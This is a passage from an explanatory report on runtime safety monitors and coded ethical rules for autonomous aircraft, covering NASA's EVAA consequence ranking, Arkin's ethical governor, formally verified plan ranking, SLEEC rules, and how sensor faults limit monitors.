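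The team also analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a program that searches mathematically for inputs on which a network violates a stated property. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an approaching intruder that had reached the minimum distance. Flight tests would have revealed this unintended behaviour only if they had included that encounter, while the analysis required no flight. A runtime monitor is still useful after such an analysis because Marabou can check only the properties that engineers think to state.

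### The X-62A and uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have also flown machine-learning software on the X-62A, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The X-62A is the modified F-16 that carried the blending filter, although a human supplied the commands in the filter tests.

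The filter tests also show that such a gate is only one of several layers. The filter's output went through a Lockheed Martin module that translated it for the aircraft's own flight controls, so the filter never moved a control surface directly. The pilot could also disconnect the filter. In a test that combined a geofence with an altitude floor, the pilot did so about 40 seconds after the filter began to intervene, ending the test. In another test, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the filter enforced the geofence and the altitude floor for ten minutes despite repeated attempts to break them.

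*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) works out safety requirements for a more direct test, a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another while a filter enforced a geofence and prevented collisions. A human pilot would fly the aircraft to and from the test range. On some flights, a scripted controller would replace the network so that engineers could test the filter with commands they had chosen, much as the Eglin team did.

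*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the X-62A was using infrared data to guide itself into position to intercept a real T-38 jet. This is progress in the software's capabilities, but it adds little to the evidence about enforcing limits, since an aircraft can complete an intercept without approaching a limit.

In spring 2026, the test aircraft in Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ programme switched between several companies' AI programs in flight. These programs chose the route, speed and altitude, while Northrop's baseline software kept the aircraft stable. The programme relied on a backup pilot aboard to catch a bad choice of route. Because the pilot was there, new software could fly after about a day of ground tests, according to Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight*.

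In a 2026 demonstration, autonomy software from Collins flew the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft, for four hours while a human operator managed the flight from the ground, Airforce Technology reported. An operator on the ground can overrule the software only while the radio link works, so onboard functions have to enforce any limit that must hold when the link fails.

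## Choosing between monitors that disagree: NASA's consequence ranking

An aircraft usually faces more than one hazard, and avoiding one can lead it into another. Suppose a delivery drone with nobody aboard is flying up a valley towards a steep slope. The ground-collision monitor calculates that only a climbing right turn will clear the slope. But a light aircraft carrying two people is approaching on the right, so the air-collision monitor requests a left turn, which would take the drone into the slope. Both monitors are correct, but the drone can make only one of the turns.

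A safety filter can settle such conflicts by penalising some violations more than others, but monitors that request whole manoeuvres need another method. NASA developed one at its Armstrong Flight Research Center in California as part of the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Mark Skoog, who had worked on Auto GCAS, led the project.

### From several requests to one manoeuvre

EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or a closed area. When a monitor predicts that the drone is about to cross a safety boundary, it requests control and reports a consequence, a measure of how bad the outcome will be if the monitor doesn't get control. It calculates the consequence from the rules of behaviour, a set of weights that all the monitors share. A function that NASA calls the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence,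 as Skoog explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). The function only compares these values, so any ethics in the system comes from the weights.

In the design that Hook and Skoog describe, the winning monitor requests a type of manoeuvre, such as a climbing left turn. A "command coupler" translates the request for the particular aircraft, and the aircraft's existing autopilot flies the manoeuvre. To predict whether a manoeuvre will work, the monitors need data on how much room the autopilot takes to fly it. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes a test stage for measuring this, in which an operator triggers the manoeuvres with a switch.

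The rules of behaviour put human safety above property and property above the mission. According to NASA, EVAA may in some circumstances let the drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes a collision with another aircraft as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. In the valley, the air monitor therefore gets control, even if the drone then hits the slope.

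This classification assumes that nobody is aboard the drone or on the slope. If the drone were an air taxi with passengers, either collision could kill people, and the three-level ordering would give no basis for choosing between them.

Ranking the mission last makes sense for parcel deliveries, but not for every flight. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog imagines a drone carrying medical supplies to an injured person in the wilderness. If the drone abandons its delivery to avoid damaging a shed, the patient may die. The rules could weight this mission as heavily as a human life, but somebody would have to enter that weight before take-off.

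### Integrity checks and a second switch

A faulty monitor could report a high consequence for a hazard that doesn't exist and take control from the others. EVAA therefore has an integrity manager, which checks whether the system's parts are healthy and their data are consistent. Hook and Skoog contrast integrity with redundancy. Three satellite receivers can agree on the same wrong position if they all receive a false signal, but a comparison with the inertial sensors may reveal the error.

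The integrity manager also checks the system's overall behaviour. Skoog lists cross-checks of the boundaries, "monitor persistence checks" and "mission progress checks". A persistence check could, for example, catch a ground monitor that keeps requesting a climb when the drone is already high above the sea.

The architecture in ASTM F3269 has one switch, and EVAA adds another for when something on board degrades. Hook and Skoog's diagram suggests that one switch chooses which function guides the flight. Normally this is the complex function, but after an engine failure it might be one that looks for a place to land. The other switch lets the collision monitors override whichever function is guiding the flight, so a drone gliding towards an emergency landing could still avoid a tower.

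### Why NASA kept the monitors separate

Skoog rejected a single monitor that covered every hazard and looked for the best manoeuvre overall, because it would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it supervised. Engineers can test a monitor for one hazard separately. He compared using separate monitors to the way pilots scan their surroundings, looking at the terrain first and then at the traffic. Pilots consider the wider picture when they plan a flight, he said, but can't do so while reacting to an emergency.

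By 2021, Skoog's team was using the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries. He thought they could probably have weather avoidance running in a simulator in less than four weeks. Certifying it would take longer, but shared code reduces the amount of software to verify. It also makes the monitors less independent, because one mistake in the shared code could affect all of them.

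Engineers can test each monitor separately and show that the ground monitor always clears the slope when it has control, and that the air monitor always avoids the other aircraft when it has control. They still won't know whether the drone survives when both monitors request control at once.

### An example with invented weights

Suppose the rules of behaviour contain these weights, which are invented for illustration:

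- 1,000 for hitting an aircraft with people aboard
- 100 for losing the drone on empty ground
- 10 for entering closed airspace
- 1 for abandoning the delivery

In the valley, the ground monitor reports a consequence of 100 and the air monitor reports 1,000, so the Moral Compass gives control to the air monitor and the drone turns left. If a map had shown an occupied hut on the slope, the designers might have set the ground monitor's consequence to 1,000 too, and they would then have needed a rule for ties.

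The Moral Compass uses only the order of the two weights, so weights of 101 and 100 would have produced the same left turn.

Multiplying each loss by its probability can reverse the decision. Suppose the drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the light aircraft if it ignores the air monitor, and a 90 per cent chance of hitting the slope if it ignores the ground monitor. The expected losses are:

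ignoring the air monitor: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

ignoring the ground monitor: 0.90 × 100 = 90

A system that minimised expected loss would turn right to avoid the slope. The highest-consequence rule would still turn left.

If each turn removes one hazard completely and leaves the other unchanged, following the highest-consequence rule in 1,000 such encounters would destroy about 900 drones but cause no collisions with the light aircraft. Minimising expected loss would save all the drones from the slope but cause about ten collisions with the light aircraft, which has people aboard. Few regulators would accept that result, which arises partly because the weighting makes a collision no worse than losing ten drones.

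If the weight for a collision were 100,000, the expected loss from ignoring the air monitor would be 1,000, and both methods would select the left turn. With that weight, they would disagree only if the chance of hitting the light aircraft were below 0.09 per cent. The highest-consequence rule is hardest to defend at very low probabilities, because it would sacrifice the drone even to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a collision.

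### Does EVAA's consequence include likelihood?

NASA's descriptions of the Moral Compass differ on whether it considers likelihood as well as severity. Skoog's slides refer to "risk-based decision making", and risk usually means severity combined with likelihood. A later NASA summary describes the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety". But when Skoog explained the calculation to Aviation Week, he mentioned only what would happen if a monitor didn't get control, and how the rules weight that outcome. In Hook and Skoog's diagram, the collision monitors pass on a manoeuvre type and a consequence, with no separate probability. These last two accounts describe the mechanism in more detail, so the Moral Compass probably compares severity alone.

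Likelihood still affects when a monitor requests control. Like Auto GCAS, the ground monitor waits until a recovery can't be put off any longer, when a collision is likely unless the aircraft manoeuvres. The example with a 1 per cent chance could arise only if the air monitor requested control much earlier than that.

NASA reduces this problem by using one monitor to keep the drone well clear of other aircraft and another to prevent an imminent collision. The first acts while a collision is still unlikely. Skoog classes staying well clear under "behavioural" rather than loss of life, so it presumably ranks below losing the drone.

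The remaining difficulty is how each monitor's trigger is set. If the drone's radar is imprecise, engineers have to give the air monitor a wider margin. The monitor will then request control at a lower probability of collision, but still with a consequence of 1,000. A worse sensor would therefore give the air monitor control more often and the ground monitor less often.

Ancel (2024) describes another NASA effort, which tested small drones that combined runtime assurance with an explicit real-time risk assessment. The drones could carry out a contingency action either automatically or through the pilot.

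### What NASA has tested

The most relevant flights began in May 2017 with a small drone. NASA wanted to see how the monitors would interact without being integrated. One demonstration included a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and control of the drone passed between the functions for following the route, staying inside the geofence and avoiding the ground. Skoog presented this work in June. His slides show that the conflict-resolution software ran in flight, but give no success rate or distances from the hazards. The demonstration didn't include another aircraft, so it didn't test the choice between saving the drone and protecting human lives.

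NASA then developed EVAA further with the FAA and the US Department of Defense, in a project called Resilient Autonomy. The plan was to add functions in four stages:

1. EVAA would only read the sensors.
2. An operator would trigger its avoidance manoeuvres.
3. EVAA would avoid the ground and other aircraft automatically.
4. NASA would add the remaining monitors, including those for forced landings and airspace boundaries.

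The team was preparing to flight-test the second stage when California's pandemic restrictions stopped the work. The engineers moved to simulators in their homes and connected the real EVAA computer to X-Plane, a flight simulator. In one demonstration, the project's software lead flew with a joystick, and EVAA interrupted him whenever it detected a hazard.

*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a report on the project, claims that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards and could handle highly complex situations better than people can. NASA's later summary adds that the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then being considered for small unmanned aircraft, but it does not give the rate. Even a very high rate would not show that the ranking works well, because most simulated encounters could have involved only one hazard.

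The planned test aircraft was the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. NASA's *Research Technology Engineering Report* (2022) reports that the project ended in 2021 after only basic functional flights of the modified HQ-90. EVAA's ground-avoidance function flew on a Cozy Mark IV, a small piloted aircraft, in late 2021. The Defense Department was planning to fund further HQ-90 flights in 2022. Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reports that NASA delivered EVAA to several other agencies for possible use on military and civil aircraft. Skoog had retired from NASA by March 2022, according to ICEAA's *Leveraging Multi-Monitor Run-Time Assurance* (2022).

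EVAA's largest flight campaign came afterwards. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes 23 missions with two Sikorsky helicopters between March 2022 and October 2023, totalling 71.7 flight hours. EVAA connected NASA's experimental software to the helicopters. In one test, a helicopter descended towards Long Island Sound at 1,100 feet per minute until the ground-avoidance function intervened. In another, the function had to avoid a virtual wall 3,000 feet high.

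However, only one of the experimental algorithms was active at a time, so the Moral Compass had no conflict to resolve. Baccheschi and colleagues list running several safety monitors at once as possible future research. They also propose repeating the encounters with uncrewed aircraft that carry their own traffic sensors.

NASA hadn't developed EVAA and the other experimental programs to the standard for safety-critical software, and relied on Sikorsky's certified system as a further layer to protect the helicopters from software errors. This let NASA change the software quickly between flights.

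The automation sometimes made a helicopter oscillate even without competing monitors, and pilots flew the low-speed encounters by hand partly to limit this. Monitors that take control from one another could also cause oscillation.

### Finding a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards

Choosing the most important monitor doesn't necessarily produce the best manoeuvre. Suppose that ten seconds before the emergency in the valley, the drone could still have cleared the slope by climbing straight ahead, and that this would also have kept it away from the light aircraft. With the same invented weights, the consequences of each manoeuvre would have been:

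| Manoeuvre | Ground collision | Air collision | Worst consequence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Climb to the right | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Climb to the left | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climb straight ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the air monitor's left turn takes priority, the drone still hits the slope. A system that compares all three manoeuvres finds that climbing straight ahead avoids both collisions.

Skoog's 2017 diagram of EVAA's next phase includes the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence". This suggests that monitors would report the manoeuvres they ruled out, so that the system could compare the reports and look for a manoeuvre that remained safe. Hook and Skoog's later diagram shows the collision monitors sending only a manoeuvre type and a consequence, so it is unclear whether NASA ever built this comparison.

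The timing of the ground monitor makes such a comparison harder. Baccheschi and colleagues explain that the monitor considers several escape manoeuvres, including climbs, descents and turns to either side, and triggers when the last available one is about to fail. This prevents unnecessary interventions, but leaves only one manoeuvre by the time the monitor requests control. If another aircraft blocks that manoeuvre, no alternative remains, even though the drone may still be in each monitor's recoverable set. To avoid this, the monitor would have to report its shrinking list of options before it needed control.

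Looking only at the highest consequence can also produce odd choices between smaller harms. Suppose turning left would violate two local restrictions with a weight of 60 each, and turning right would violate one with a weight of 100. The Moral Compass would turn left, although the weights of those two violations add up to 120. This is reasonable if avoiding the most serious harm must always take priority, as with human life, but it is harder to justify for noise and privacy.

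### Rapid changes of control

According to Skoog, a monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is no longer about to cross the safety boundary. EVAA is therefore an unlatched design and has the same risks as the quadcopter at the geofence. With several monitors, control can also pass back and forth between two recoveries.

In the valley, the air monitor might turn the drone left until its path no longer crossed the light aircraft's, and then release control. The ground monitor would take over and turn the drone right, which would make the paths cross again, and the air monitor would take control back. Each reversal would bring the drone closer to the slope.

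A minimum time in control would prevent the fastest reversals, but it could keep control from the ground monitor after the other aircraft had passed. Suppose both monitors request control four seconds before the drone reaches the slope, which is the latest it can safely start its turn. If the air monitor keeps control for three seconds, the ground monitor gets it one second before the slope, which is too late. The engineers would have to test the minimum time for each pair of monitors, because a delay that is safe for one pair may be dangerous for another.

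A person supervising the drone would also need to know which monitor was controlling it and why. *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022) describes work on a display for this purpose. The display can't help much during a four-second conflict, but the supervisor could use it afterwards to understand the manoeuvre.

### Who sets the weights

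Skoog stressed that EVAA leaves the choice of weights to a regulator or whoever has authority over the area of operation. Aviation Week's Graham Warwick gave the example of a delivery drone that leaves open country and enters the airspace over Tulsa, Oklahoma, where it loads the city's rules on issues like privacy and noise. During NASA's own tests, some people worried that the aircraft would disturb wild animals. According to Warwick, Skoog responded by building that concern into the rules.

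This division of labour means a council doesn't need to understand flight software to discuss whether avoiding a school playground should rank above delivering a parcel on time, and engineers don't have to settle that political question in code.

But the weights can't be entirely separate from the safety tests. Because the Moral Compass uses only their order, raising a weight changes nothing until it exceeds another. It then reverses the outcome of every conflict between those two monitors. If Tulsa ranked noise above damage to the drone, the drone might fly into situations that tests in open country hadn't covered. A national regulator could limit this by fixing the order for deaths and collisions and letting cities adjust only the lower ranks.

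Skoog proposed testing whether an aircraft follows its rules by putting it through many hazardous situations, in simulation and in flight, until the data showed that it could be trusted as much as a human. Such tests can show that EVAA applies the weights correctly, but not that the weights are good. An Aviation Week reader made this point by asking about a moral compass defined by Nazis or al-Qaida, whose ranking EVAA would apply just as reliably as any other.

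## Ethical rules applied before an action is carried out

EVAA compares consequences when a hazard is seconds away. Other researchers apply ethical rules earlier, before the aircraft begins an action or even takes off. Some of their gates block forbidden actions, while others rank the available plans and pick the least bad one, or check a whole mission on the ground.

### A veto on forbidden actions

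Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the "ethical governor" for armed military robots. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out. In simplified notation:

output = ρ if ρ is not in U, and the null response if ρ is in U

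Here ρ is the proposed response and U is the set of unethical uses of force. The null response means the robot doesn't use force. The governor also reports which rule blocked the action, so the planner or operator can look for an alternative.

Nobody could list every member of U, so the designers describe it with logical conditions, such as a prohibition that applies whenever a target is close to a protected cultural site. The governor allows an action only if no prohibition applies and the mission's orders require force. Refusal is the default, which makes sense because people can usually correct a needless refusal but not an unlawful attack.

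In the prototype, a robot whose attack the governor had blocked resumed its mission, which it could do because the veto covered only the use of force. But vetoing flight actions can be unsafe. If an aircraft is running out of fuel and every landing site breaks some rule, a gate that rejects them all leaves the aircraft to come down wherever the fuel runs out. In ordinary flight, designers can replace the null response (taking no action) with a verified backup, such as hovering or returning to base. In an emergency, the backup may break a rule too, so the gate needs a way to choose between bad options.

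### Ranking plans that all break a rule

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher, Webster and colleagues let an unmanned aircraft break an ethical rule when every alternative is worse. Their program makes high-level decisions much as the Executive does. It has a library of plans, which they assume are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. The program compares plans ethically only when no plan in the library applies or when one it tried hasn't worked.

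The team drew its test cases from talks with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one case, the fuel system reports low fuel. The program tries to land but can't find a safe site, so it requests other options from a separate planner. The planner returns three and labels each with the principles it might violate. A higher rank means a worse violation.

| Landing site | Principles at risk (rank) |
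|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500-foot rule (2), damaging the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), breaking the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), breaking the 500-foot rule (2) |

The program first compares the worst violation of each plan. The worst violation is at rank 5 for the field with people and rank 4 for the other two sites, so the program rules out the field with people. The remaining sites have one violation each at rank 4, so the program compares them at rank 3. The field with power lines has a violation there and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. If two plans violate different numbers of principles at the same rank, the program chooses the plan with fewer violations.

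This rule makes finer distinctions than EVAA's Moral Compass, which considers only the highest consequence, but it also ignores likelihood and degree. A field with one person in a far corner gets a 5, the same as a crowded field, and a remote chance of hitting someone counts as much as a near certainty.

The rule also depends on someone entering the ranks correctly. In another test case, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A piloted aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, a staff member is standing to the right, and there are runway lights to the left. According to the text, hitting the piloted aircraft is the worst outcome, and the program turns left into the lights. The printed code, however, lists the four ranks in reverse order, so the stated rule would send the aircraft straight into the piloted one. The error is probably only in the printed listing, since Dennis and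 colleagues report the left turn, but the same error in a real aircraft would reverse its ethical priorities.

### What the model checker proved

For the formal proof, the team used a third emergency. A drone meets another aircraft head-on and turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turning left breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2).
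- Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4).
- An emergency landing risks that collision too (rank 4), as well as hitting something on the ground (3) and breaking the 500-foot rule (2).

The program tries the left turn and, when the intruder matches it, returns to base.

The modelled intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so the model checker explored every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. It confirmed four properties, one for each principle, which together mean that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every plan not yet tried violates something at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. Larger models may take far longer. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties of the team's unmanned aircraft took four days.

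The four properties don't establish the team's conclusion that the program always makes the most ethical choice. They would also hold if the program tried the emergency landing before the return to base, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Under the comparison rule, the return to base is clearly the better plan. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties could establish that the program always picks the best plan, but they don't report checking any.

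A stronger set of properties would still describe only what the program has stored in its memory, which the researchers call its beliefs. The formulas refer to the plans the program believes are available and the violations it believes each plan involves. In the fuel emergency, suppose a cyclist is on the "empty" road, hidden by a hedge. If the program lands there and hits the cyclist, the proof remains valid, because the landing was the best choice according to the planner's labels. A later version of the work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), acknowledges this limit by saying that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

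In these experiments, the labels came from planners the team wrote by hand for each scenario, so nobody tested whether a real planner could label its plans correctly. The proof still narrows an accident investigation, because if the choice is correct for any set of labels, engineers can concentrate on the sensors, the planner and the ranking.

The proof also leaves out time. The program waits after each manoeuvre to see whether it has worked. If two aircraft are closing at 400 feet per second and each wait lasts ten seconds, the distance between them shrinks by 4,000 feet with every failed attempt. An aircraft could try its plans in the correct ethical order and still collide during the second one. A collision monitor therefore has to be able to interrupt the ethical program.

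### Checking a mission before launch

A gate that works on the ground has more time. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, describes a mission as a chart of goals with arrows between them. A goal ends when it succeeds, when it fails for good, or when the vehicle recognises that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The third outcome has its own arrow because the right response to it often differs from the response to a breakdown. For instance, a drone that can't photograph a dam because its camera has failed should go home, but one that finds swimmers in the picture might ask its operator what to do.

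The team translates the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a reasoning program can use to draw conclusions. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which impending violations it can recognise. The program can then check that the vehicles are capable of the mission, that no route through the chart breaks a constraint, and that at least one route might achieve the goals. A constraint can also require a human commander's consent before any use of lethal force.

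The ontology language, OWL, makes these checks less strict than they sound because it treats missing information as unknown, not false. If the mission needs a vehicle that can recognise swimmers and the planners forget to name one, the reasoning program may infer that some unnamed vehicle has this ability instead of reporting an error. It may also conclude that two names refer to the same thing unless somebody has stated otherwise. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

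Their proof also depends on substantial assumptions. The ontology records only whether a vehicle can recognise a violation, and what counts as a violation is defined elsewhere. The team assumes that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities. A drone whose plan forbids both flying over a crowd and entering a hospital's airspace would need further instruction if the wind left it no other route. The team developed its ideas partly through sea trials with underwater vehicles rather than aircraft.

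### SLEEC rules

All these designs need somebody to turn principles such as privacy into instructions that a computer can follow. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a method for this based on SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that" and can include a deadline and a series of exceptions that begin with "unless".

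Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how to develop such rules. Engineers list what the machine can detect and do. They work with lawyers, ethicists and users to choose the principles that matter and find a measurable stand-in for each one. For a firefighting drone that films buildings, the principle might be privacy and the stand-in a warning to anybody who is about to be filmed. Because the drone has a loudspeaker, the group can write a rule that requires this warning. In the version given by Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, the drone must sound the alarm within 2 seconds when the camera starts and a person is nearby.

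Calinescu and colleagues want the project to stop if the group can't find a workable combination of rules and abilities. They consider cancelling it for this reason a good outcome.

Rules that look harmless separately can conflict. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two more for the same drone:

- When the battery is critical and the air is below 25°C, which suggests that there is no fire nearby, go home within 1 minute.
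- When the alarm sounds, do not go home for 5 minutes, so that the noise doesn't disturb the operators at the base.

Their model checker found the conflict. The battery becomes critical at 20°C, and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires the drone to go home and the second forbids it.

The same tool can be used to check a design against the rules. In one such check, a version of the drone's software broke the 5-minute rule by going home with a critical battery one second after sounding the alarm. The rule seems worse than the software's behavior, because keeping a drone in the air on a nearly empty battery to spare its operators noise endangers anyone underneath. A violation shows that the rules and the design conflict, but engineers still have to decide which one to change.

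A set of rules can also be too strict even when none of the rules conflict. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call for help when somebody is lying on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot would never call an ambulance for the people who need it most. The tool LEGOS-SLEEC finds such faults by checking the whole set of rules against what the robot must still be able to do. The repaired rule blocks the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree, so the robot also needs a way to test whether a person is responsive.

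Writing the rules is hard for the people whose judgement they should express. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a trial in which eight specialists, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, found it difficult and slow, partly because the first version of the tool didn't point out simple mistakes such as undefined events. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), by another group, describes using a language model to explain conflicts in plain words. A mistaken explanation could mislead the people revising the rules, but they can check their revision with the model checker.

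### Running the rules during operation

Until recently, most of this work covered only the stages before a machine starts operating. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software that evaluates SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules while a robot is working and overrides its planned tasks when a rule requires something else. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. In 750 tests with random conditions, the software always chose the response that the rules required, taking 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most.

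A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about a metre in that time. The check is fast enough for decisions such as going home, but far too slow for gating control commands, as the quadrotor filter did every 4 milliseconds. The time also grows steeply with the number of rules. Evaluating about 300 clauses took up to 300 milliseconds, and doubling the number of clauses roughly quadruples the work. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most machines to need tens of rules, not hundreds.

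The software can override a task only when the robot is in a stable state where a change is safe. An aircraft in the last seconds of a landing may not be. Any command generated by the ethical rules should therefore pass through the collision and terrain monitors like any other.

The 750 tests compared the software with the rules, so they couldn't reveal a bad rule. One of the nine rules covers a patient who isn't ready for a meal. The robot reminds the patient to eat, with separate exceptions if the patient is asleep, is in the REM stage of sleep, or is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). In the last case it must alert a nurse. But the software applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also hold. A patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia therefore gets a reminder to eat, and this rule doesn't alert the nurse. As Calinescu and colleagues describe the language,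 the outermost exception that holds decides the response, so the nurse would get the alert. Two teams can therefore interpret the same rule differently, which a formal language is meant to prevent.

GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario* shows that the group has also run the firefighting drone's rules. In the published example, the camera starts at 10°C with a person nearby, and after 40 milliseconds the software orders the drone home. Because of conflicts and redundancy, however, the programmers had switched off three of the five rules, including the one against going home for 5 minutes after an alarm. They had coded that rule as an instruction to go home after 5 minutes, which would end a mission that the original rule allowed to continue.

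### Objections to coded ethics

A rule about people works only if the aircraft can detect people. In the drone's rules, "person nearby" is either true or false, and Brutzman and colleagues concede that they assume a robot can recognise an imminent violation. Arkin's governor requires a minimum certainty about what a target is before it allows force. This requirement suits a veto because the robot can refuse to act when it is uncertain. An aircraft that must land can treat a field as occupied when it is unsure, but this doesn't help if it is unsure about every field.

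"Harm" is even harder to check because it depends on the situation. Dennis and colleagues note that moving ten metres to the left may injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. They therefore replace "do not harm people" with a concrete rule for each phase of flight, such as "do not collide with people". A computer can check this more easily, but the rule misses indirect harm, such as injury to a driver who swerves to avoid an aircraft landing on the road.

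Another objection is that any ranking takes sides on contested values. Dennis and colleagues' general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, but their brake-failure case treats damage to the runway lights as worse than damage to the aircraft. Both orders are defensible, and the reversal was presumably not meant to make a point. Consulting more people doesn't necessarily produce an answer. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight hypothetical uses it described. Such a survey shows where people are uneasy, but its results can't be used to decide which field an aircraft should land in. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting the values of everyone concerned doesn't guarantee a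 correct system, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

The best reply is that a system without an explicit ranking still involves value judgments. A rule to land at the nearest open space implies a policy on people and power lines, even if nobody has written down or discussed that policy.

Fixed rules also fail in unforeseen situations. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable set of circumstances. Autili, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, object to fixing ethics at design time when machines make decisions with ethical implications as they run. De Sanctis and colleagues' software accepts new rules while the robot is operating, but an update can create new conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous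 Systems* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose consent to tracking changes while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. The controller gets stuck because continuing to track the patient would violate the new consent, while stopping would violate the duty to monitor. An aircraft should accept new rules in flight only if somebody has already checked them against the old ones, and it still needs a backup in case the check missed something.

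A learned system might cope better with new situations, since it doesn't need a rule for each one. But engineers can't easily tell what values it has learned, or correct one without affecting the rest. The reversed ranks, the awake patient and the altered 5-minute rule are embarrassing mistakes, but anyone who reads the rules closely can find them. In a neural network, engineers might discover similar mistakes only after an accident. This is a good reason to keep the final check in written rules, even if a learned planner proposes the actions.

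The common view in the passenger aircraft industry is that designers should prevent such choices from arising and leave any that remain to the pilots. Fuel reserves and alternate airports make a forced landing on a road very unlikely, and a second braking system does the same for a loss of braking on the runway. This approach is more convincing than any ranking so far because it reduces the number of emergencies, whereas a ranking only affects who is harmed in them. Operators of uncrewed aircraft can do much the same by having people approve emergency landing sites along the route after inspecting them before take-off. The aircraft then needs a ranking only if it can't reach any of these sites.

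## Sensors, learned perception and what a monitor cannot see

Every gate described so far compares sensor data with limits. If the data are wrong, even a correct monitor gives no protection. The quadcopter at the geofence stopped 2.5 metres short of the fence according to its position estimate. If that estimate had been off by 20 metres, the quadcopter could have stopped 17.5 metres beyond the fence, even with the monitor and the backup function working as verified.

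A monitor's inputs can fail in three ways, which need different remedies:

- **Noisy estimates.** The sensor measures the right quantity with some error. If engineers know how large the error can be, they can add a margin to cover it.
- **A shared sensor.** The complex function and the monitor rely on the same sensor, and one fault misleads both, so the monitor approves the mistake it was meant to catch. This is a common-cause failure. The monitor needs information that the same fault can't affect.
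- **An unreported hazard.** If a drone's radar can't detect thin cables, carrying three such radars won't help. The drone needs another kind of sensor, a map of the cables, or a ban on flying where there might be any.

Adding monitors doesn't necessarily protect against a fault in an input they share. In the hypothetical formation flight "Have Leash", a software collision filter, a monitor for the aircraft's own limits and a human pilot all guard against the neural network's mistakes. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, all three use the same synchronised input. The limit monitor checks only quantities such as speed and angle of attack, so the pilot is the only backup for the collision filter. If the input gives the wrong position for the other aircraft, the pilot can still look out of the window, but an uncrewed aircraft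 has no such independent check.

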